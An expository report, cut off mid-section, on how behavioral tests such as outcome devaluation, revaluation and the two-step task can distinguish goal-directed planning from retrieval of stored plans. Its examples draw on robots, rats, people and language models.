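# Telling means-end inference from plan retrieval by behavior

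## What the two explanations claim and what a test must do

Means-end inference is working out what to do by combining a goal with information about what actions cause and require. Plan retrieval is producing a plan, or its next step, because the system stored or learned it earlier for similar situations. Either process can lead an animal, a person or a computer program to its goal. Comparative psychologists, philosophers of mind and AI researchers have tried to tell which process produced a given success, usually with only behavior as evidence.

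*The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2010) opens with the thoughts of someone who wakes up needing a haircut. The barber down the road will want to talk philosophy, so the one in Camden Town is a better choice. The tube will be crowded and the day is fine, so it makes sense to walk, and therefore to put on a particular pair of shoes. Only this reasoning connects the shoes to the haircut. But a man who has walked to the same barber every month for ten years puts on the same shoes without thinking, and a neighbor who saw one of the two walk by could not tell whether that person had reasoned or acted from habit.

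Behavior of this kind therefore has two rival explanations. The system may have worked the plan out (the inference account) or drawn on what it had stored (the retrieval account). A behavioral criterion, or mark for short, is an observable pattern of action, error, learning or timing that someone offers as evidence for one account over the other.

### A robot, a locked room and five actions

Suppose a robot stands in a hall. A parcel lies in a storeroom behind a locked door, and the key hangs on a hook in the hall. The robot has one gripper, which is empty, and its goal is for the parcel to be in the hall. It can perform five actions. An action's preconditions are what must be true before the robot can perform it, and its effects are what the action makes true.

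| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take key | Robot in hall; key on hook; gripper empty | Key in gripper |
| Unlock door | Robot in hall; key in gripper; key fits lock | Door unlocked; key stays in lock; gripper empty |
| Enter storeroom | Robot in hall; door unlocked | Robot in storeroom |
| Pick up parcel | Robot and parcel in storeroom; gripper empty | Parcel in gripper |
| Carry parcel out | Robot in storeroom; parcel in gripper; door unlocked | Robot and parcel in hall |

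This way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe. Each STRIPS action has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, put the scheme formally. If S is the set of facts now true, then doing an action gives

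new state = (S ∪ facts added) − facts deleted,

provided the preconditions hold in S; if they do not, the result is undefined. A plan solves the problem if its actions, applied in order to the starting state, lead to a state in which the goal holds.

A system that infers can start from the goal and work backward, as STRIPS did:

1. The parcel is not in the hall. Only *carry parcel out* would put it there, and that needs the robot in the storeroom, the parcel in the gripper and the door unlocked.
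2. To get the parcel into the gripper the robot must *pick up parcel*, which it can do only in the storeroom and with the gripper empty.
3. To be in the storeroom it must *enter storeroom*, and for that the door must be unlocked.
4. To *unlock door* it must have the key in its gripper.
5. To *take key* it must be in the hall, with the key on the hook and the gripper empty. All of that is already true.

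The chain has reached the facts, so the robot can now run it forward: take key, unlock door, enter storeroom, pick up parcel, carry parcel out. Running it forward also reveals a problem that the backward chain misses. Taking the key fills the gripper, which must be empty to pick up the parcel. The plan works only because the key stays in the lock. If the robot were still holding the key, the fourth action would fail unless the robot first put the key down. The example is also simple because only one action can supply each missing fact. Usually several actions could, and the planner has to search a branching tree of them.

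Subbarao Kambhampati (2023), in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling that knowledge into an executable plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. Means-end inference is the process of assembling the plan.

A robot could instead have the five actions stored in order in a list headed "parcel in locked storeroom". It would recognize the situation and follow the list. An observer would see the same actions in the same order with the same result, although the list contains no preconditions or effects and nothing in the robot connects the key with the door.

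An engineer may have written the list, or the robot may have inferred the plan last week and kept it, as STRIPS saved its solutions and reused them. The question is therefore what the system did on this occasion, regardless of whether anyone reasoned the plan out earlier.

### Four grades of retrieval

A fixed list is a feeble rival, since it covers one situation and nothing else. Other stores are a good deal more capable.

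The weakest general form of plan retrieval is an exact table that lists an action for every situation. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 situations, and thirty allow more than a billion. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that this is the ordinary trade of storage space for speed, and that one can store reactions for whole classes of situations. The dispute was about engineering, but it also matters for testing, because the larger the domain, the less plausible it is that a system stores a complete table for it.

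The next kind of retrieval finds the nearest matching plan and substitutes names. A robot that has a plan for fetching a crate from a locked cellar can reuse it by replacing "crate" with "parcel" and "cellar" with "storeroom". Fikes and colleagues built a careful version, in which the program replaced the particular rooms and boxes in a finished plan with blanks. Blind substitution could break the plan, because if one step can push boxes only out of room R2, the step before it must still take the robot to R2. Their program therefore proved each action's preconditions again before it stored the general plan, which amounts to doing some of the inference in advance. Language models may do something looser, for which Kambhampati coined the term "approximate retrieval". *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote at the NeurIPS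 2025 conference, explains it as interpolating an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data. Retrieval followed by repair, in which a system fetches an old plan and works out how to fix the parts that do not fit, lies between the two explanations.

A learned policy that generalizes is stronger again. A policy is a rule from situations to actions, which a system can follow without looking ahead. The teleo-reactive programs that Nils Nilsson introduced in 1994 are a hand-written relative, and *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes how they run: the robot scans an ordered list of conditions from the top and does the action beside the first one that holds. For the parcel, six lines are enough:

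- parcel in hall: stop
- parcel in gripper: carry parcel out
- robot in storeroom: pick up parcel
- door unlocked: enter storeroom
- key in gripper: unlock door
- otherwise: take key

Nothing in this robot represents what any action will bring about, yet its behavior looks purposeful. If someone knocks the parcel out of its gripper, it picks the parcel up again, and if the door is unlocked, it goes past the key and straight in. A programmer wrote this robot's policy, but a policy can also be learned through training, and a learned policy can carry over to situations that only resemble the old ones. Learned policies often rely on cached values, which are running estimates of the long-run reward that follows each action in each situation. Researchers call it model-free to choose by these values, and model-based to choose by consulting a representation of what leads to what.

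The strongest grade is a cached map of what follows what. Its best-known form is the successor representation, a table of how often each state is expected to follow from each other state, with later visits counting for less. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the entry for a later state s′, starting from s, as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ], with s₀ = s,

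where E is the expected value, 1(…) counts 1 when the robot is in s′ and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The value of a state is then the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward at the state it refers to. Let γ be 0.9 and let each run end on delivery. On the usual route the robot holds the key after one action, so the entry for that state is 1, and it delivers the parcel after five, so the entry for delivery is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If delivery is worth 10 and nothing else is worth anything, the starting state is worth 6.6. If the key becomes worth 10 and the parcel nothing, the robot changes two rewards, redoes the sum and gets 10, without tracing any route.

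Such a system loses the detail of single steps. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, point out that it cannot solve many tasks in which the consequences of actions have changed, because the old consequences are built into the totals. Whether to call it retrieval is partly a matter of taste, since the border is not sharp. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* calls it "a world model that enables planning". This report counts it as retrieval because the system looks up its predictions instead of deriving them when it chooses.

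### Why success is not evidence

Every one of these robots delivers the parcel, given a store that covers the job. Many different processes can generate any one behavior, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They recommend looking less at whether a subject solves the problem and more at its errors, biases and other patterns. Making the problem harder does not help by itself, since a hard question is easy for anyone who has seen the answer. Kambhampati's example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned something about the candidate's reasoning, but interviewers now mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

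What a test needs is a result that would be likely if the system infers and unlikely if it retrieves. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio,

P(pass | inference) / P(pass | retrieval).

The odds on inference after a pass equal the odds before the test multiplied by this number. Suppose someone leaves the storeroom door unlocked, with the key still on its hook, and watches whether the robot goes straight in. If a robot that infers does so nine times in ten, allowing for occasional sensor faults, and a robot with the fixed list does so one time in ten, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. An observer who started at even odds should be 90 percent confident of inference after a pass.

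But if the rival is the six-line policy, which can handle an unlocked door, and its chance of passing is 0.8, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and even odds move to about 53 percent. The robot has done the same thing in both cases, but its pass is now much weaker evidence because the better rival is also likely to pass. A pass therefore means little until the experimenter says which grade of retrieval it is supposed to exclude. A failure is more informative than a pass here, because its ratio is 0.1/0.2, which halves the odds on inference.

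These figures are invented. In real cases the bottom number is the hard one to obtain, because it depends on what the system has stored, and nobody has a complete inventory of that for a wild-caught animal or a large language model.

### Six marks

Researchers have proposed six main marks, and each corresponds to a change in the robot's task.

- **Changed goals.** A system that infers should choose differently once the worth of an outcome changes, before any new practice (psychologists call the change revaluation), so make the key valuable and the parcel worthless and see whether the robot keeps the key or leaves it in the lock as usual.
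- **Changed routes.** It should also adjust when the way to the goal changes, so show the robot that a side door to the storeroom now stands open and see whether it still goes for the key.
- **Recombination.** It should be able to join actions that it learned separately, so train the robot to unlock doors in one job and to carry parcels out of open rooms in another, and then lock a parcel in.
- **Rejection of failing means.** It should pass over an action that cannot work, so hang up a key that plainly does not fit and see whether the robot leaves it on the hook.
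- **Transfer.** It should cope with arbitrary names (obfuscation) and with unfamiliar rules about what actions do (novel dynamics), so call the five actions by nonsense words, or move the robot to a building where no lock turns while the lights are on.
- **Cost of processing.** It should need more time or computation when there is more to work out, so put the key in a locked drawer, and the drawer's key in a locked cupboard, and time the robot's first move.

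A mark is necessary for inference if every system that infers would show it, so a failure rules inference out. It is sufficient if only a system that infers would show it, so a pass establishes inference. A necessary mark makes the numerator of the ratio 1, and a sufficient mark makes the denominator 0. The two are easy to confuse. Sensitivity to changed goals is close to necessary, because a robot that registers that nobody wants the parcel but keeps fetching it can hardly be choosing its actions in light of its goal. It is not sufficient, because a cached map shows the same sensitivity. Growing processing time is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a fast planner may not show it and a slow search through a large memory may.

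The philosopher David Papineau ran into the same problem with recombination. In *Human Minds* he considers whether only humans produce novel behavior, meaning behavior aimed at an outcome to which it has never led in the experience of the agent or its ancestors, and concludes that such behavior is practically universal among animals. His first example is a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators. If it has only those two dispositions, it will not shake a tree to get apples when a predator appears and it has none to throw. But simple conditioning is enough to produce other novel behavior. A dog that has learned to associate a bell with food will approach when the bell sounds, though neither it nor any ancestor ever gained anything by approaching a bell. None of the six marks is strictly sufficient, if only because a store with an entry for every possible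 test would pass them all.

Even the absence of a necessary mark counts against inference only when the system had the information it needed. A robot that never noticed the side door will go for the key however well it plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) raises the further worry that a language model might form internal representations of what it will write later, and that these could shape its text without leaving any trace a behavioral test could detect.

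## Changed goals: rats whose food was made worthless

A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing in order to get the food, or only because pressing has produced food in that box before. Psychologists can test this by making the food worthless to the rat and seeing whether it still presses, a method called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson reported the first successful case in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, summarize the experiment, which had three stages.

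1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rats ate the pellets. One group ate them and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other group had pellets and illness too, but at separate times. Over several rounds the first group ate fewer and fewer pellets.
3. The lever came back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. The group that had fallen ill after eating pressed less than the other group.

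Pressing the lever had never made any rat ill. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions: that the lever yields pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting. Illness alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill.

### The missing food

If the pellets had kept coming during the test, a rat that pressed from habit would have gotten a nauseating pellet and pressed a little less the next time. By the end of the session, its record could have looked just like that of a rat that had worked out beforehand that pressing would bring a nauseating pellet.

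Rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats had two levers and a signal for which one to press. Some of the rats then had sucrose pellets paired with lithium chloride, while others got a harmless salt solution. In a test without food, both groups strongly preferred the correct lever, so they had learned the task. But the rats that no longer liked the pellets pressed as much as the rats that still did. They pressed less only when the pellets returned. An experimenter who ran only that second test would have concluded that these rats were sensitive to the goal, even though they showed no such sensitivity in the test without food.

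Another problem with using a single lever is that a rat that has gone off its food may simply be less active. Experimenters address this by giving the rat two levers that earn different foods, then letting it eat its fill of one food. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports such a test on three groups of rats with different drug treatments. For the first five minutes neither lever delivered food, and all three groups pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, whereas a less active rat would have pressed less on both.

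### A worth that the rat has to taste

The rats' sensitivity has an odd limit. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for water, with the order reversed for half of them. The rats then had one half-hour session in which the same two actions earned a sucrose solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterward to put them off the sucrose. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to have that effect.

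During the sucrose session the two groups had worked at nearly the same pace. The first group averaged 5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions a minute, and the second group 5.5 and 6.5. The next day, with no sucrose on offer, the rats that had fallen ill at once performed the second action less often than the others did (p < 0.01), but they performed the first action just as often.

That is strange behavior for an animal that works backward from its goal. If the sucrose is not worth having, the first action is not worth doing either, since its only use is to let the second one produce sucrose. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats fell ill at once, and before the test half of them tasted sucrose again while the rest got water. The rats that had tasted the sucrose again did cut back on the first action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat must learn by tasting the sucrose that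 it now dislikes it before that dislike can affect the first action. On their account, the last action changes sooner because it is partly a direct reaction to the expectation of food.

Robert Rescorla found that a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing even when the rats had not tasted the food again. But unlike the rats in the earlier Cambridge experiments, his did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever may have been close enough to the food to count as the last step in getting it.

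Both passes and failures are therefore hard to interpret. A rat that slows down on the action nearest the food gives only weak evidence of inference, because a conditioned reaction to food could produce the same change. If a rat carries on with an action earlier in the sequence, it may not know that its tastes have changed, which it couldn't work out by reasoning about levers.

### Longer training and habit

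In 1982 Adams reported that the devaluation effect depends on how much the rats have practiced. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the pellets were worthless, but rats that had made 500 did not.

The test is useful largely because heavily trained rats fail it. If every rat passed under every condition, a pass might reflect something trivial about rats and pellets. But the outcome depended on the training, even though the species, lever and food were the same. The heavily trained rat is like the man who has walked to the same barber for ten years.

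Dickinson argued in 1985 that pressing becomes a habit because the rat stops experiencing the connection between pressing and reward, not because of the number of presses. A practiced rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it no longer has periods when it presses less and gets less. He pointed out that brief training also produces habits if the schedule makes the rate of reward depend only loosely on the rate of pressing.

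Psychologists expected to find the same in people but have had trouble doing so. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in healthy volunteers by training them far beyond what the task required. Four laboratories later ran a joint experiment, with its plan registered in advance, and also found no overall effect of the amount of training. People do have habits, so a few laboratory sessions may be too little training, or the test may be too easy for someone who has been told which outcomes no longer count.

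Some of the earlier evidence for human habits is doubtful too. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reexamined a task in which participants had seemed to respond regardless of outcomes. Other tests showed that they knew the outcomes well enough for that knowledge to have guided their responses. So a person who fails a devaluation test may still have been acting on what they knew.

### Belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a general standard they had based on such experiments five years earlier. Under this standard, an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if there is experimental evidence that the animal acts because it believes the action brings about some result and because it desires that result. This is close to means-end inference in its simplest, one-step form.

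Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, an experimenter has to change what the action causes while leaving the worth of the result alone. The usual method is contingency degradation. The contingency between pressing and food is the difference that pressing makes:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

If a press brings food 5 percent of the time and a second without a press never does, ΔP is 0.05. Now the experimenter begins to give free food in 5 percent of the seconds without a press. Food is then just as likely without a press as with one, so ΔP is zero. A rat that presses because it believes pressing brings food should slow down. A habit that grows stronger whenever food follows a press should persist, because food still follows 5 percent of presses.

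Rats generally do press more slowly. But they experience the new arrangement during the test, so cached values have time to adjust. The running estimate for doing nothing rises until it matches the estimate for pressing. A devaluation test without food gives a system no chance to relearn, so it is the cleaner test.

In an experiment with chicks published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger reversed the contingency by making a food bowl move in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that stood a meter from the bowl and ran a meter toward it ended up two meters away. If it had backed off a meter, the bowl would have reached it. The chicks kept running at the food and could not learn to get it by running away. Their running fails the belief criterion, even though few things animals do look more purposeful than running up to food.

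Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to the standard, arguing among other things that no experiment tests a belief in isolation, because one can always save the hypothesis by changing some background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and claim only practical value for their criteria. They give an example of the problem themselves. Rats that become thirsty instead of hungry work differently for a sugar solution only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who tested rats without that experience might wrongly conclude that they were acting blindly, when the experimenter had changed the wrong thing.

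Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that the chicks still reached the food about 30 percent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a reasonable belief that running toward food gets you food. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signaled food, and pecked at it. The experimenters then canceled the food on every trial on which the bird pecked. The pecking died away, so the food came back, and then the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in forty trials. The pecking was revived by food that came when the bird did not peck, though those trials should have taught it to hold back. This is a good answer for pigeons but less conclusive about the chicks, since the record comes from one bird of another species performing a different behavior, although Heyes and Dickinson say that such schedules tend to produce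 the pattern.

The remaining disagreement is about whether to test animals in unnatural circumstances. Allen and Bekoff thought that the tests took too little account of how an animal evolved and lives, and chicks did not evolve to deal with a bowl that moves away as they approach it. Heyes and Dickinson think that is the reason to use it. They argue that evolution has fitted unreasoned behavior to ordinary circumstances, where it will look rational, so the tests need circumstances in which the usual connections fail.

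They seem right about that, as long as the conclusion is about the action and not the whole animal. Someone riding a bicycle with reversed steering can know exactly which way to turn the handlebars and still fall off, because that belief doesn't control their hands. Similarly, Hershberger's result is evidence against inference as the source of the chicks' running, but it doesn't settle what else a chick may be able to work out.

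### What a store of plans can still do

Passing a devaluation test rules out two explanations that could otherwise account for a great deal of animal behavior. The first is a bare stimulus-response habit, which links the box and the lever to pressing. The habit contains no information about the pellets, so devaluing them elsewhere can't weaken it. The second is a cached value for pressing, which also stays the same until new experience updates it.

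An animal that only retrieves stored plans could also pass this test, if its plans are listed by goal. Suppose the robot from the locked storeroom has a cabinet of fixed lists, one labeled "parcel" and another labeled "key." When the parcel becomes worthless, the robot stops using the first list and passes the test without inferring anything. A rat's entry could be as simple as "in this box, when sucrose is wanted, press." A rat with that entry and a rat that infers are both likely to pass, so a pass hardly favors either explanation.

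Devaluation is an especially easy test for a store of this kind because it only takes a goal away, so the robot only has to leave a list unused. A harder test would be to give value to something that had never been a goal. Suppose the robot has only ever fetched parcels, and someone offers to pay for an unlocked door. The cabinet has no list with that label, but a robot that knows the effects of its actions would take the key, unlock the door and stop there. A successor representation could also pass this test, so detecting one requires a change of route.

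### Devaluation for language models

A language model usually gets its goal from the prompt, so the obvious alternative to means-end inference is that the model retrieves a plan that fits the goal. If a user asks for a flight instead of a train, the model writes a different itinerary, whether it works out the journey or draws on similar itineraries in its training text. To match the rat experiment more closely, an experimenter has to let the system learn from reward which outcomes its actions produce, and then change the value of those outcomes.

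Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a design for this. They ask whether an AI agent could help decide between two explanations of compulsive behavior. People who act compulsively may have a weak grasp of what each action earns, or their habits may be strong enough to override their goals. In the proposed experiment, an agent learns through reward to respond to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless. They can do this silently, by no longer rewarding it during a phase of its own, or they can announce the change to the agent in words. The final test gives no feedback, for the same reason that the rats got no food.

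The choice between the two ways of devaluing matters because "This outcome is now worthless" is close to an instruction to stop. A model trained to follow instructions might comply without connecting the outcome to any particular action. If the change is silent, the agent has to apply what it learned in one phase to another.

Language models also pose a problem that rats do not, because they have read about devaluation. An agent that adjusted after brief training but not after long training would reproduce the classic finding, but it might only be repeating the pattern described in published text about habits. That would be an indirect form of plan retrieval, in which the agent draws on what is known about how such experiments turn out.

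Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is to ask models from other developers to predict the result. If these models get its direction and approximate size right, the result cannot distinguish a habit from a continuation of text. The second is to describe the training history to a copy of the model that never had that training, and see whether reading the description is enough to produce the same behavior. Schulz and Scheuber tried the first check on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories of trauma and fell after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the rise and the fall, including their size. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states, and found none on a text-trained machine that had tested and ruled out text continuation as the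 explanation.

A successful prediction does not show that the agent lacks the process, since an agent that chose by outcomes could give the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber also concede that many processes can solve devaluation tasks because the tasks are so simple, so behavior alone is weak evidence of which one an agent uses. They put most weight on silencing the pathway from cue to response inside the network and checking whether the agent becomes sensitive to outcomes again. This requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart, and it is no longer a purely behavioral test.

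Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a related term for something different. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

A model scores 2/3 if it builds a tower 17 centimeters high when random choices would give 15 and full use of its abilities would give 18. Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks before building. The score measures how much of its ability a model used, but a model could score 1 without reasoning, by following a well-learned routine for building towers.

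In one of Everitt and colleagues' additional measures, the model has to estimate the height of a block from noisy readings and may take as many as it likes. Four readings halve the typical error of one, and it takes sixteen to halve it again, so a model that keeps measuring for little gain seems to care about the result. But language models can also get stuck repeating the same output, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the number of readings therefore does not distinguish "between habitual and deliberate behavior." A devaluation step would help. The experimenter could tell the model partway through that the height no longer matters and count how many more readings it takes, since a model stuck in a loop would probably keep measuring.

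## Changed routes: tests that separate a cached map from looking ahead

To expose a system that relies on a cached map of what follows what, an experimenter has to change where the steps lead while leaving the rewards alone, because making an outcome worthless cannot reveal that reliance.

### Two doors and two rooms

Suppose a robot can start a run at door A or door B. Door A opens onto corridor C, which leads to room E, where a delivery earns 10. Door B opens onto corridor D, which leads to room F, where a delivery earns 1. Either run ends in the room. The robot has made both runs many times, and it discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 for each step of delay.

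A model-free robot keeps one number for each place. After every step from a place s to the next place s′, it corrects the number for s by a fraction α of its error:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r(s) is the reward at s. With practice the numbers settle at 9 for corridor C and 8.1 for door A, and at 0.9 for corridor D and 0.81 for door B. The robot picks door A because 8.1 is the larger number, and nothing in that number records that it came from room E.

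A model-based robot stores where each step leads and what the rewards are, then calculates the value of each option when it has to choose. Door A leads to C, C leads to E, and E is worth 10. The two-step delay reduces that value to 8.1, and the robot also picks A.

The third robot has a successor representation. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how brains might learn about several kinds of reward at once, derives it from the definition of value. Let T be the table of single steps, with the probability of going from s to s′ in row s and column s′, and let r be the list of rewards. The value of a place is the reward there, plus the discounted reward one step on, plus the twice-discounted reward two steps on, and so forth:

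V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r,

where I is the table that pairs each place only with itself. The sum in brackets is the successor representation, M. It is a geometric series, so it has a closed form:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹, and V = Mr.

This M counts the present place too, so its entries for later places are γ times what they would be under the definition given earlier, which starts counting one step on. For the doors and corridors it looks like this:

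| From | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Door B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Corridor C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Corridor D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Only the rooms give reward, so door A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and door B is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. All three robots choose door A, so we can't tell them apart by watching them on ordinary runs.

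Next, the experimenter swaps the rewards. She sets each robot down in corridor C, where it finds that room E earns 1, and then in corridor D, where it finds that room F earns 10. The robot never visits a door during this phase. Then it has to pick a door, and the right choice is now B.

The model-free robot has corrected its numbers for the corridors and rooms, but it can correct a door's number only by stepping out from that door. Its number for door A is still 8.1, so it picks A. The robot with the cached map changes two entries in r and redoes the sum, which gives 0.81 for door A and 8.1 for door B. It picks B, and so does the model-based robot after tracing both paths.

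Next she puts the rewards back, lets all three robots recover their old values, and swaps the paths, so that corridor C leads to room F and corridor D to room E. The robots again learn this in the corridors only, and the right door is still B. The model-based robot replaces two single steps, traces A to C to F and B to D to E, and picks B. The robot with the cached map has corrected its rows for the corridors, but its row for door A still has 0.81 under room E, so it still values door A at 8.1 and picks it.

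| System | Rewards swapped (value of A, B) | Paths swapped (value of A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 8.1, 0.81: picks A, wrong | 8.1, 0.81: picks A, wrong |
| Successor representation | 0.81, 8.1: picks B, right | 8.1, 0.81: picks A, wrong |
| Model-based | 0.81, 8.1: picks B, right | 0.81, 8.1: picks B, right |

It is fair to fail the cached map, even though M = (I − γT)⁻¹ would give the right answer if the robot put the new T into it. A robot that did so would be using single steps to work out where door A leads, which is looking ahead. The formula describes the values that the cached rows gradually reach after long practice. Russek and colleagues stress how closely this gradual learning resembles model-free learning, since the same kind of error correction that learns a value can learn a row of the table. After a step from s to s′, the row for s moves a little toward a 1 for s itself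 plus γ times the row for s′.

That is also why the experimenter must keep the robots away from the doors. If α is high enough, one new run from each door would correct the cached map, and the test would no longer distinguish using the map from looking ahead.

### People on both tests

Psychologists give people these tests using pictures instead of rooms. In the design described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they say which of the two first pictures they would rather start from.

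In an experiment of this kind published in 2017, 58 people each played twenty games: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped paths and four in which nothing changed. They rated their preference between the two starting pictures before and after the change, and the score was how far the rating moved toward the start that was now better. Ratings moved further after a reward swap than after a path swap (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But a path swap still moved them much more than no change did (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001).

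Neither system alone predicts this. People who only looked ahead should have done equally well on both tests, and people who only consulted a cached map should not have changed their ratings at all after a path swap. A model that averaged the two systems fitted the ratings.

Another possible explanation is that people find a new path harder to learn than a new reward. A second experiment controlled for this. Eighty-eight people steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a room that they could always have reached from a middle room but had had no reason to enter. The paths stayed the same, so participants had only a reward to learn. A cached map still fails here because it records where the participant used to go from the middle room.

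If the difficulty came from learning new paths, people should have adapted to the new reward in the neglected room as easily as to a reward swap, but they did not. The odds that a person switched to the better first move were about 1.9 times as high after a reward swap as after the new reward in the neglected room, and about 2.2 times as high as after a change of paths. The two harder conditions did not differ reliably from each other. These results are difficult to explain unless people rely, at least in part, on something like a cached map.

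People's partial success after a path swap is less clear evidence of looking ahead than it seems, because a robot could also succeed by replaying memories while idle. After learning about the swapped corridors, it could replay an old memory that door A opened onto corridor C and apply its learning rule to that step. This would update the row for door A using the corrected row for corridor C, and with enough repetitions the 0.81 would shift from room E to room F. At the test, the robot would only have to look up the answer. Even the model-free robot could succeed this way, since replaying the same step would lower its number for door A to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. AI researchers have long used this method in a family of algorithms called Dyna. Four experiments that gave people a distracting task alongside a revaluation test favored a similar arrangement, in which a planner trains habits offline and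 those habits then determine choices.

Someone who passes the path test has joined steps learned separately, but may have done so before being asked. In the picture experiment, people took longer to answer after a path swap than after a reward swap, which suggests that they did some of the joining when asked. The difference was modest (p < 0.05), however, and a better check would leave people no idle time between the change and the question.

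### Two rockets

A revaluation game takes many trials to set up and ends in one informative choice. The two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues used in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), produces an informative choice on nearly every trial.

In a popular version, the player chooses between two rockets. Rocket 1 flies to the red planet on 70 percent of trials (a common transition) and to the blue planet on 30 percent (a rare one), and rocket 2 does the reverse. On each planet, the player chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the player has to keep learning.

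Suppose rocket 1 takes the player to the blue planet, which is rare, and an alien there pays. Someone who repeats whatever worked will take rocket 1 again. Someone who uses the structure of the task will switch to rocket 2, because the good news was about the blue planet and rocket 2 usually goes there. The two ways of choosing predict different patterns over many trials:

| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based |
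|---|---|---|
| Common, rewarded | Stay | Stay |
| Rare, rewarded | Stay | Switch |
| Common, unrewarded | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, unrewarded | Switch | Stay |

These are tendencies, since a player also weighs earlier trials. The sign of model-based choice is an interaction, meaning that the effect of reward depends on the transition. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both influences.

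The task is poorly suited to detecting a cached map because where the rockets tend to fly never changes. Only the planets' rewards change, so every trial is a small reward revaluation, and a successor representation produces the model-based pattern as readily as looking ahead does. The pattern was supposed to rule out model-free choice, but it turned out not to do that reliably either.

### Habits that look like plans

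The problem began with an attempt to make planning more worthwhile in the task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows by simulation that planning earns a player nothing extra in the original version. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) got the same result in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, where their model-free program won a reward on 55.8 percent of trials and their model-based program on 55.7 percent. People may plan anyway if an experimenter has explained the game to them, but an animal that gains nothing by planning is likely to use an easier strategy.

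Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a version with sharper contrasts. Common transitions happened 80 percent of the time, and each planet had one alien. One planet gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planning now had an advantage, earning rewards on 64.9 percent of trials compared with 59.4 percent for the model-free program. But the model-free program now showed the interaction that was supposed to mark a planner, even though it had no access to the transitions.

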